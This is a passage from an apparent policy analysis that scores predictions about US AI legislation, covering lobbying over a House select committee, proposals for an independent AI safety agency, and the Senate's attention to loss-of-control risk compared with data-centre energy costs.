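The lobbying over the select committee matches the theory almost exactly, including the motive. But the only evidence for it is one report about some incoming leaders, and a temporary committee is a much smaller threat than a permanent agency. Representative Ro Khanna has called for a regulator like those for nuclear energy and aviation, El-Sayed wants an independent safety agency, and the superintelligence bill depends on such an agency. There are no reports yet of existing agencies opposing these plans, but they may see no need to while the plans are unlikely to pass. If the House creates a strong select committee in January over the chairs' objections, this score should change.

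#### 7. Nearer victims: too early, leaning towards support

Testing the prediction properly would require a count of hearings, committee approvals and votes, which nobody has published. The clearest comparison supports the prediction. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permitting that would also protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. Senators introduced it in September, the same month as the superintelligence ban and the Stop Rogue AI Act, but Crowell & Moring's survey mentions no comparable vote on either of those. Even at Hawley's hearing, Senator Ashley Moody of Florida talked about fraud and harm to children.

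Loss of control nevertheless got much more attention than before, with a Senate investigation, a hearing and a presidential accord in a single month. At the end of the year, its main competitor for attention was an issue that the prediction had not included.
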